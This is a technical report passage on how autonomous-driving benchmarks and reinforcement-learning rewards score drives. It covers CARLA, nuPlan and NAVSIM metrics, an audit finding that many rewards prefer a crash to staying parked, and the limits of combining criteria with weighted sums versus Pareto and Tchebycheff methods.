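The new score always rises with x, so the car gains by continuing. The old score multiplied x by a penalty factor that shrank exponentially as x grew, so it peaked partway along the route whenever infractions were frequent enough.

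Under the new formula, a system that could predict its own mistakes would still score higher by stopping before it made them. A car that completes 90% of the route without an infraction and then stops scores 90. If it finishes the route but runs a red light in the last 10%, it scores 100/1.4, or about 71. However, people may also want a car to stop to avoid a likely collision.

### nuPlan and NAVSIM

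nuPlan, a benchmark from the self-driving company Motional, places a planner in scenes from recorded human driving. In its closed-loop tests, the planner's decisions move the simulated car. Motional's *nuplan-devkit* documentation sets out a score between 0 and 1 for each scene:

$$S = M \times \frac{5\,T + 5\,E + 4\,V + 2\,C}{16}$$

T is 1 if the time-to-collision never falls below 0.95 seconds, and 0 otherwise. E is the car's progress along the recorded driver's route divided by the driver's own progress, capped at 1 so that going faster than the driver doesn't raise it. V measures compliance with the speed limit and reaches 0 when the car's speed over the limit, averaged across the scene, is about five miles an hour. C is 1 only if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits that Motional derived from human driving.

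M is a product of multipliers. It becomes zero if the car:

- causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or more than one with objects such as traffic cones;
- strays more than 0.3 metres outside the drivable area;
- drives more than six metres against the traffic within a second;
- makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress.

One at-fault collision with an object halves the score, as does driving between two and six metres against traffic. Motional's table also lists a weight of 5 for driving direction, but under the scoring rules it is a multiplier, as in the formula above.

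The multipliers rank some conflicts sensibly. A car that brakes harder than the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s² to avoid a child loses at most 2/16 of the score through discomfort, whereas hitting the child reduces the score to 0. But the score can't rank drives that all get 0. If the human driver moved off and the planner stays parked, the planner scores 0, the same as if it had run someone over. A planner that would otherwise stay parked can therefore raise its score by driving but can't lower it, however dangerously it drives. The cut-off for progress is also abrupt. An otherwise perfect drive with 19% of the human's progress scores 0, and one with 20% scores 0.75.

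NAVSIM, another benchmark built from recordings of real driving, uses the same structure. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula for its current score, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score. The score is the product of four terms (no at-fault collision, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights) and a weighted average. In that average, progress and time-to-collision have weight 5 each, and lane keeping and two measures of smoothness have weight 2 each. *Driving on Registers* (2026) compares this score with the earlier version, which had no term for traffic lights. It also points out that the averaged terms allow compromise, for example between comfort and progress.

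The new score relaxes rules in a way that Abouelazm and colleagues had found missing from published rewards. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that a term counts as fully satisfied whenever the recorded human driver also violated it. If the human crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van, a planner loses no points for doing the same. The designers therefore don't have to list every justified exception, but the score relies on the human driver's judgement. If that driver ran a red light through inattention, the planner may run it too without penalty.

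The full test also includes follow-up scenes that start near where the planner's first trajectory ended. NAVSIM evaluates each one over four seconds, with traffic that reacts to the car, and gives more weight to those that start closest to where the planner finished. The benchmark then multiplies the weighted average by the score for the first scene. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first scene and has a weighted average of 0.8 in the follow-ups gets 0.72.

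Small changes to such a formula can make results hard to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for scores from before and after a correction to the human-behaviour rule. CARLA similarly advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

The three benchmarks cover the eight attributes unevenly:

| Attribute | CARLA 2.1 | nuPlan, closed-loop | NAVSIM, current score |
|---|---|---|---|
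| Progress | Share of route completed | Distance relative to the human driver | Progress term |
| Time | Slow driving and timeouts | Only through progress | Only through progress |
| Collisions | By type of object hit | At-fault collisions and near misses | At-fault collisions and near misses |
| Law | Lights, stop signs, emergency vehicles | Speed limit, direction | Lights, direction, lane |
| Fuel | None | None | None |
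| Wear | None | None | None |
| Passenger experience | None | Acceleration, jerk and turning | Smoothness |
| Effects on others | Mainly collisions and obstruction | Mainly collisions and near misses | Mainly collisions and near misses |

Developers also use these scores to build planners, so what a score omits can also be missing from a planner's objective. According to *DriveFuture*, NAVSIM's score was originally the rule a planner used to choose between candidate trajectories. The system in *Driving on Registers* trains on the separate sub-scores.

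## What do published driving objectives reward?

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from specialist driving venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, and half of the ten used the CARLA simulator. The results therefore describe early research systems, not commercial robotaxis.

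The audit applies eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, added without a safe method | 13 of 19 rewards contained shaping |
| Preference order | A ranking of two drives that contradicts clear human agreement | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
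| Risk tolerance | Acceptance of more crashes than people would accept | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained cars that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count given |
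| Trial and error | Weights tuned until the trained car behaves well | All 8 teams that answered |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

The most common attributes in the ten rewards were time, collisions and progress. Judging that a reward leaves something out is subjective, and in the 2021 version of the audit Knox and colleagues counted an omission only as a warning.

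Incomplete descriptions matter because a reward's weights are hard to interpret without the rest of the problem's definition. A penalty of 0.1 per step deducts one point a second if the car makes ten decisions a second, but only a tenth of a point if it makes one. Readers also need to know whether a collision ends the run, since a car that can't continue loses all the reward it would have earned later. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, discount factor, step length and conditions that end a run.

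### Rewards for how to drive

Thirteen of the 19 rewards contained shaping, and two more had terms that arguably count as shaping. Some of these rewards favoured overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles. Others penalised leaving the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel, changing lanes or having the turn signal on. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

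One of the two debatable terms encouraged the car to use the right-hand lane when that lane was free. Some American states require this by law, so the term measures lawful driving there but counts as reward shaping elsewhere.

A term for a real outcome can also discourage a safe action. For example, a fuel-cost term penalises hard acceleration even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this does no harm if the weights are right, because the collision penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty and the optimiser will still accelerate. Trading one real outcome for another at the right rate improves the drive as a whole. But if the optimiser gives up a real outcome for a shaping bonus, the return can rise while the drive gets worse.

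Designers can add reward shaping safely, for instance with the potential-based method of Ng, Harada and Russell. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but none separated it from the true reward or discussed any guarantee that it was safe. Only two acknowledged using it. One of these, on a racing game, reported that its cars took poor lines partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track. Five of the eight papers didn't report returns, so readers can't easily tell a faulty reward from incomplete training.

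### A crash halfway or a parked car

People struggle to score drives consistently, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues chose two drives that they expected everyone to rank the same way. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays safely parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, because the tenth paper's task appears to make collisions impossible. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

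| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, with the reward published with CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving by turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving at a prescribed speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
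| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

To calculate these figures, Knox and colleagues left out discounting, assumed near-ideal driving up to the crash, and used a one-kilometre route where they couldn't work out the length. For the crowd task, they print a crash return of −515.71, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their later calculations.

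The reward published with CARLA gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage, which is equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In the task with a separate motion planner, the car receives 7.5 points a second for having clear space around it. After half a minute it has 225 points, and a collision then deducts 50, the same as running out of time.

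All nine rewards rank arrival above a crash. A crash ends the run, so the car loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. This gives a car that can drive well an incentive to avoid crashing, even when the explicit penalty is tiny. A low crash penalty becomes a problem when arrival is unlikely or impossible. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car blocked by an obstacle, where the accumulated penalty for waiting can exceed the penalty for a collision. The roundabout reward has this problem because it deducts one point a second and ten points for a collision. If the obstacle never moves, the car can lose 50 points by waiting out the 50-second limit, but only about ten by driving into the obstacle straight away.

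One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher was for the racing game, to which road-safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is six out of eight. CARLA's current benchmark score has the same fault, because a car that hits a pedestrian and stops halfway along its route scores 25 (50 for route completion × 0.5 for the collision), while a parked car scores 0.

### How much crash risk an objective accepts

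The crowd and intersection rewards rank a crash below staying parked, but they may still accept too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues ask how likely a successful trip has to be before driving is as good as staying parked. If p is the probability of success, the two are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The crash risk 1 − p that solves this equation is the objective's *indifference point*. At any higher risk, leaving the car parked scores better than driving.

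Suppose an objective awards up to 100 points for a 10 km trip, in proportion to progress, and deducts 150 points for a crash. A car that stays parked scores 0, and one that crashes halfway scores 50 − 150 = −100. If half of all trips end in such a crash, the average score is 0, the same as for parking. The car then averages one crash per 15 km, with 10 km from each completed trip and 5 km from each failed one. This objective therefore rates a car that crashes every 16 km on average above one that stays parked.

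Here the car earns ten points per kilometre and loses C points per crash, so the indifference point is always one crash per C/10 km. To require fewer than one crash per million kilometres, the designer has to set C at 10 million.

The crowd reward scores driving above parking as long as crashes are less frequent than one per 1.02 km. For the intersection reward, the threshold is one per 0.11 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from driving drunk. The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, but its threshold is still about 2,000 times that estimated rate. Seven of the nine rewards score driving above parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

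The comparison per kilometre is rough, and it makes the two stricter rewards look somewhat more lenient than they are. Their tasks cover about 40 and 20 metres of difficult driving, whereas the human figures include long stretches of easy road. Police reports also leave out many minor collisions. But the two rewards also look lenient per attempt. The crowd reward allows a crash on one trip in 26, and the intersection reward allows one on one crossing in six.

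An indifference point shows how much risk an objective permits, which can be far more than a trained car takes. The self-play reward of Cornelisse and colleagues gives +1 for arrival and −1 for a collision. A crash therefore scores below parking, but without discounting, driving scores as well as parking even with one crash for every arrival. Their cars still caused collisions in only 2.1% of scenes with recorded human traffic, because replacing crashes with arrivals always raises the return. A lenient penalty causes harm when avoiding risk means giving something up, such as the trip. People sometimes decide not to drive in severe weather, but a car with this objective would set off.

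### Why rare accidents make learning noisy

A penalty of 10 million gives the 10 km trip a strict indifference point, but it also makes the returns extremely variable. Suppose a car crashes once per million kilometres, or on about one trip in 100,000. Nearly every trip has a return of 100, and the rare crash has a return of almost −10 million. If q is the probability of a crash, the standard deviation of a single trip's return is

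$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\bigl(100 - (50 - C)\bigr) \approx \sqrt{10^{-5}} \times 10^{7} \approx 31{,}600$$

With C = 150, the same car's returns have a standard deviation of about 0.6.

At the higher penalty, the car's true expected return is about 0. If engineers average the returns of 10,000 trips, they will usually see no crash and get an average of 100, but a single crash lowers it to about −900. To reduce the typical error to 10 points, a tenth of the reward for a completed trip, they would need around ten million trips. Dividing all the rewards by a large number doesn't help, because it shrinks the differences between policies as much as the noise.

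*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that the penalty for an accident must be very large to keep accidents rare, using the example of a car learning to overtake. An accident has a return of −r, and every other run has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes. Accidents with probability q lower the expected return by qr. When qr is very small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher than a careful one. To keep the accident probability down to q, the designer therefore has to make r much larger than 1/q.

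With accident probability q and accident penalty r, the variance of the return is roughly qr², which is larger than r. If q is one in a billion, r might have to be ten billion. The standard deviation is then about 316,000, although every run without an accident scores between −1 and 1.

This variance directly affects learning. A policy gradient method multiplies each sampled run's return by a term that indicates how to make that run's actions more likely, then averages the results. A single crash can outweigh thousands of ordinary runs, while a batch without crashes contains no evidence of how heavily crashes are penalised. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is roughly an estimate of the typical return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. The variance also grows with the number of decisions in a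 run, which was about 250 in the merging task they studied.

If a run has probability q of ending in an accident, a learner needs 1/q runs on average to see one, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that maximises the expected return needs at least that many. This assumes accidents occur at their natural rate. In a simulator, engineers can stage dangerous situations much more often and then give them less weight in the average, provided they know how common those situations really are. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead remove safety from the learned part of the system and enforce it with fixed constraints. Their argument is about how hard it is to optimise a strict objective, and it leaves open whether a single number can express the right trade-off between progress and accidents.

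### The car that refuses to move

A strict penalty can also stop a car from learning to drive. When C is 10 million, a car that still crashes on half its trips has an expected return of about −5 million, while staying parked has a return of 0. The algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous to use, so the car stays parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve. On this view, designers have good reason to keep collision penalties low.

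Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty that works best in training depends on how well the car already drives. A low penalty may work early in training, but it has to rise as the car improves. The true reward defines the task, so it shouldn't change with the car's skill. They suggest either starting with a reasonably good policy or using a lower penalty as temporary shaping. For shaping, the designer fixes the true penalty in advance, starts training with a much smaller one and gradually raises it to the true value.

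Knox and colleagues leave it to future research to show in practice that learning can work with strict rewards. Raising the penalty gradually may get the car moving, but once the penalty reaches 10 million, the returns are as variable as if it had been that high from the start.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. All eight started with a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and then changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

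This may be why the audit found no catastrophic loopholes. If a car learns to drive in circles, the designer notices and changes the reward. But tuning removes only the faults that appear in the tests, with the algorithm and amount of training the designer used. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers usually train longer on the final reward than on earlier versions, which gives the final car more time to find faults. Tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used during tuning.

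Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate for tuning shaping, as long as designers keep the shaping separate from the true reward. They also consider it appropriate for correcting the true reward when a trained car's behaviour changes the designers' understanding of what they want. For instance, a designer who rides in a car that always brakes late may realise that passengers' fear should count. Lowering the collision penalty just to get the car to move is different, because the designer's view of how much collisions matter hasn't changed.

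In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of tuning leads to *overfitting*, where a reward works with the learning setup used to design it but not with others. Their computational experiments confirmed that it does. They then observed 30 expert practitioners designing rewards under controlled conditions and found that 68% overfitted their rewards to a particular algorithm or to its settings, such as the learning rate.

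Most of the experts' rewards also failed to express the task correctly. The experts tended to assign points according to how good each action seemed in each situation, but a learning algorithm maximises the total. Suppose a designer gives a car 20 points for arriving, which ends the run, and half a point for each second it waits at a safe distance behind another car. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but 40 seconds of waiting earns as many points as arriving, so a car that can stay in the queue for longer than that scores more by waiting than by finishing the trip.

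### Later attempts to check rewards

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most driving rewards simply added up their terms without weighting them by importance. Other rewards used weights, often tuned by hand. The reviewers didn't repeat the eight checks, but they found no other comprehensive framework for validating a reward function. They also doubt that people can apply the checks by hand to a task as complex as driving, where a reward may encourage bad behaviour in situations nobody has thought to examine. They propose automatic validation, starting with programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios.

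A driving scenario that looks safe can reveal a fault in the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method that selects new scenarios to help a designer improve a reward. In tests with a simulated designer whose true reward the researchers knew, the method led to better rewards than choosing scenarios at random or by how difficult they appeared. In one useful scenario, the car crashed on a road with only two human-driven cars. A designer who tested the reward only in heavy traffic could easily have missed the fault.

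*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectory distributions agrees with a person's. These distributions can include risk, as when a policy usually reaches its destination but occasionally crashes, so the comparison can cover both which outcomes the person prefers and what odds they accept. The metric can mislead a designer if the person's answers don't reflect what they really believe.

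Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A model writes several reward functions as computer code, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful reward using feedback on the results. The paper compares six published methods on simulated robots, not cars, and tests 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

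One of the methods, CARD, screens new rewards before training by checking whether they rank successful runs above failed ones. All nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested would pass such a check, since each ranks arriving above crashing. The fault in seven of them appears only when the comparison includes a parked car.

Automated tuning also needs a way to score the trained policies, and that score can be faulty. In a small study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated whether they had completed the task and how naturally they had moved. The benchmark scores correlated with these ratings at 0.58 for completion and 0.47 for naturalness, and some robots scored well while moving in unnatural or even harmful ways. The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as the methods improve,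 unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

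## What is lost when several criteria are added into one number?

Some reasonable preferences don't correspond to any set of weights, so changing the weights can't fix every fault in a weighted sum. Adding the criteria together also discards information that people need to understand or revise a decision. Even so, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in this kind of problem.

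### What a fixed exchange rate permits

Suppose an objective awards one point for each minute saved and deducts 1,000 points for a collision. Saving one minute then offsets an extra collision risk of 1 in 1,000, and saving ten minutes offsets 1 in 100. A fleet that saves a minute on each of 1,000 trips but causes one extra collision gains and loses the same number of points. Raising the penalty increases the time needed to offset a collision, but enough saved time can offset any finite penalty. If the objective also rewards comfort without a cap, enough smooth kilometres can do the same.

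Some goods can be traded against each other at fixed rates, as a weighted sum assumes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. Each weight is a mineral's price per kilo, so the weighted sum is the market value of the output.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the risk of injury rises faster than the force of an impact, and that many light bumps don't amount to one violent crash. A designer can account for this by converting each impact into an estimate of injury before adding it to the sum. But the sum still trades injuries against travel time at a constant rate, so the tenth injury counts for no more than the first.

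### How units and typical sizes change the weights

A weight can only be interpreted together with the unit of the attribute it multiplies. If a designer switches from metres per second to kilometres per hour, every speed value becomes 3.6 times as large, and the weight on speed must be divided by 3.6 to keep the ranking unchanged.

A term's effect on the total also depends on how often it applies. A lane penalty of 0.01, applied ten times a second, adds up to 48 points over an eight-minute drive, which is more than twice a reward of 20 for arriving. Mertens and colleagues corrected for this in a simulation of monthly work schedules, where one score accumulated daily and another applied once a month, by dividing the daily score by 30 so that both would count equally.

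An attribute's influence also depends on how much it varies between the available policies. Suppose comfort and progress both have weight 1, but comfort ranges from 0.90 to 0.95 while progress ranges from 0.2 to 1. The largest gain in comfort can then offset a loss of only 0.05 in progress, so the policy with more progress nearly always scores higher.

Designers often rescale attributes to deal with this. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, convert each measurement m to a number between 0 and 1:

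$$\tilde{m} = \frac{m - \min(m)}{\max(m) - \min(m)}$$

They then average the rescaled measurements into scores. Rescaling removes the units, but it makes the exchange rates between measurements depend on the most extreme values in the data. If the hardest braking on record is 5 m/s² and the gentlest is 0, a difference of 1 m/s² changes the rescaled value by 0.2. A single new reading of 10 m/s² would cut that to 0.1, halving the effective weight on braking even though the assigned weights have not changed.

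### The Pareto front

Some policies can be compared without deciding how much of one criterion is worth how much of another. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving from one policy on the front to another with different scores always worsens at least one criterion.

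Elayan and Kontar looked for such a front in recordings of partly automated cars turning left at city intersections or driving on a freeway in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment for safety, efficiency and "interaction", which they measured by how smoothly the car moved. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were undominated. These averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.76 for interaction, compared with 0.76 and 0.50 for the rest.

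The low percentage is weak evidence that the cars drove badly. A share this small can arise by chance in a large data set. If the three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 of the roughly 19,000 moments would be undominated. The traffic also differed from moment to moment, so a car may have driven as well as it could even in a dominated moment.

### A compromise that no weights select

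Suppose a designer can choose between three policies, with higher scores being better. Policy A scores 10 on safety margin and 0 on speed, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. All three are on the Pareto front, because each beats each of the others on one criterion. If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

| Weight on safety | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
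| 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

C never has the highest total, whatever positive weights a and b are chosen. A totals 10a and B totals 10b, so their average is 5a + 5b. C totals only 4a + 4b, which is below that average, so at least one of A and B has a higher total than C.

On a graph with safety on one axis and speed on the other, all points with the same total lie on a straight line. Maximising the total means moving that line outwards until it touches the last available policy. C is never the last policy touched, because it lies on a part of the front that curves inside the straight line from A to B. If C scored 6 on both criteria, it would lie outside the line from A to B, and any safety weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

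A designer who tunes the weights in the original example will see the car switch from B to A as the safety weight passes 0.5, with nothing in between, and might wrongly conclude that no moderate policy exists. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), the weighted sum likewise switches between the two ends of a non-convex Pareto front.

*A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (2019) states a condition under which every Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of the criteria. Any blend of two options must itself be an option, and it must score at least as well on each criterion as the same blend of their scores. Small trade-offs between speed and fuel use often meet this condition. But driving also involves choices where a compromise between the options is poor, such as whether to overtake,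 and then some Pareto-optimal choices may not maximise any weighted sum.

The evidence from path planning is mixed. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) warns that weighted sums can miss good trajectories and that the Pareto fronts in these problems are often discontinuous. It also reports that Mitchell and Sastry had earlier accepted that the method could overlook a feasible path, but that non-convex parts of the front caused no trouble in their own experiments. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes weighted sums as problematic when the shape of the front is not known beforehand, as is usually the case when someone designs a driving reward.

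### Average results and single trips

A car that follows policy A on one trip and B on the next averages 5 for safety and 5 for speed. Its averages are better than C's scores on both criteria, although each trip is extreme.

The survey illustrates this with an example adapted from White (1982), in which three actions earn rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two criteria each time they are taken. Alternating between the first two actions gives a higher discounted total on both criteria than always taking the third, provided the discount factor γ is above one half. If the alternation starts with the first action, the second criterion earns nothing until the second step, so its discounted total is 3γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds the third action's 1/(1 − γ) only when γ > 1/2.

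Losing C is therefore harmless if only averages matter, because some mixture of the policies that a weighted sum can select will always do at least as well as a policy in a dent. But the sum doesn't determine the proportions of that mixture, so somebody has to decide on them separately. At equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them total 5, and at any other weights A or B alone scores highest.

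Averages can also be the wrong way to judge a policy. A pedestrian who meets the car on a fast, dangerous trip is not made safer by its cautious driving the day before. The survey makes the same point about medicine, where a policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither relief nor side effects. The averages could look excellent, but both patients may be unhappy.

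To express this distinction, let **G** be the list of scores from one trip and u a utility function that turns the list into one number. Judging average results means maximising

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$$

while judging each trip means maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

Suppose u is the worse of the two scores:

| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average | Average utility per trip |
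|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

Alternating is better if averages matter, but C is better if each trip matters. A weighted sum ranks them the same way in both cases, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so no choice of weights can represent a preference for balance within each trip.

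Applying a utility to average, monthly or daily outcomes can lead to different behaviour, as Mertens and colleagues illustrate with a simulation of three employees of differing skill who shared three tasks involving toxic substances. When the utility applied to average monthly doses, the learned schedule protected the two more skilled workers at the third's expense. When it applied to each month separately, the workers rotated and all three stayed near the monthly limit, though they sometimes exceeded the daily one. A utility for daily doses mostly kept people on the tasks that suited their skill. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for each version, which may account for some of the differences.

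Several timescales can matter at once. A car passenger, for instance, might mind both a single violent jolt and an hour of constant swaying, and a utility function applied at only one timescale may miss one of them.

### One number that isn't a sum

Judging each trip by the worse of its two scores, which is still a single number, selects C. In this example, the problem therefore comes from adding the scores, since a different scalar objective avoids it.

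Taking the worse score is a simple case of the *Tchebycheff* function. This function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point, such as 10 for safety and 10 for speed, multiplies the shortfall on each criterion by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result. With weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for both A and B but only 3 for C, so C wins. The survey reports that, with the right weights and a small extra term to break ties, this function can select any policy on the Pareto front. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three Pareto-optimal policies, where a weighted sum can find only two and a Tchebycheff function can find all three.

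Such functions don't always work better in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares the Tchebycheff function with the weighted sum in reinforcement learning. The Tchebycheff function found solutions in dents. It performed better in one experiment, but the weighted sum was more effective in the other.

Most learning algorithms rely on the return being a sum of step rewards, so they have difficulty with these functions. The survey's example is a utility equal to the lower of two running totals. A system reaches the same state with totals of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then take an action that adds (4, 4) or one that adds (0, 5).

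| Totals so far | Worse total after adding (4, 4) | Worse total after adding (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 3 | 7 | 3 |

The best action depends on what happened earlier, even when the state is the same. A sum of step rewards can't reproduce this, because rewards from earlier steps add the same amount to the return whichever action comes next. The same action is therefore best whatever happened earlier.

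The designer can solve this by recording the running totals as part of the state. Each step then earns the change in utility:

$$r_t = u(\text{totals after step } t) - u(\text{totals before step } t)$$

Over a trip, these differences add up to the final utility minus the starting utility because the intermediate terms cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping. But tracking the totals makes the problem far larger. Two totals with 100 levels each can multiply the number of states by 10,000, and according to the survey, such growth can make the problem intractable.

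Recording totals for each trip doesn't help if the utility applies to averages over many trips. If a coin toss decides whether to follow policy A or B, the expected return always lies between their separate expected returns. So no expected return can match the utility in the earlier table, which gives 5 for an even mixture and 0 for either policy alone.

### What the total leaves out

In the station example from the start of this report, a ten-minute drive with no hard brakes and an eight-minute drive with four hard brakes both have a return of 10, so the total doesn't show which criterion a drive did poorly on.

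Hayes and colleagues describe a household robot that destroys a vase. When its owner asks why it didn't swerve, a system with a single learned value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With a separate estimate for each criterion, it could report that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then check whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or whether its estimate was right but a gentle bump would have mattered less than the vase.

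The total also doesn't show how similar the alternatives were. In the example with A, B and C, equal weights give A and B the same total, although one is very cautious and the other very fast. A small gap between totals can mean that two drives were nearly identical or that large differences cancelled out. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every gap ten times larger but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the size of a gap has no meaning by itself.

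If priorities change, the old total doesn't show which policy is now best. Friedman and Fontaine (2018) note in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system trained on one fixed set of weights then needs retraining.

Engineers can easily keep some of this information by logging collisions, braking and travel time separately, even when the optimiser works only on their sum. Benchmarks do this when they publish separate infraction rates. These logs cover only the drives that happened, so to explain a rejected action, the system also needs a separate forecast for each criterion. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) recommends such forecasts as part of a wider dispute about reward and intelligence.

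### Choosing weights before seeing the options

Designers usually have to set the weights before they know which trade-offs are possible. Friedman and Fontaine's test problem is simple enough to show this exactly. A particle must travel 90 units along a line and stop at its goal, using as little time and fuel as possible. Its acceleration can't exceed 1, and fuel use is the total amount of acceleration and braking.

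The best plan is to accelerate fully for a time a, coast, and brake fully for the same time. This takes a + 90/a units of time and 2a units of fuel. If time has weight w and fuel has weight 1 − w, then without discounting, the weighted cost is lowest when

$$a^2 = \frac{90\,w}{2 - w}$$

| Weight on time | Travel time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 28.7 | 7.2 |
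| 0 | Never arrives | 0 |

Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 cuts fuel use by 8 units and adds about 3 units of time. Lowering it again to 0.25 cuts fuel use by less than 4 more units and adds nearly 7 units of time. Someone who wanted to halve the fuel use of the fastest run would need a weight of 0.4, but could only learn this by solving the problem first, and driving has no formula that relates the weights to the results.

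Hayes and colleagues call the usual trial-and-error choice of weights "semi-blind", because weights that nobody tried may give a much better policy. They cite research on controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. One team got acceptable results with a single reward, but a later team compared several utility functions and found better policies.

Trying many weights only partly helps. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* reports that many settings led to solutions the search had already found, and that covering every combination becomes infeasible as objectives are added. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* reports that evenly spaced weights often produce very unevenly spaced trade-offs.

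People also find it hard to choose weights without seeing the alternatives. According to the survey, choosing among real alternatives can be much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs, so decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences. Setting the weights first also leaves the decision to engineers. Vamplew and colleagues object that the engineers of a self-driving car are probably not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for putting it on the road.

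### Does every decision imply weights anyway?

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that the trade-off remains even if nobody sets weights. Overtaking adds some risk to save some time, whether or not anyone has specified how much risk a given time saving justifies. The survey favours multi-objective methods but accepts much of this argument. It assumes that somebody always reduces the scores to a single utility before a policy runs, even if only in their head.

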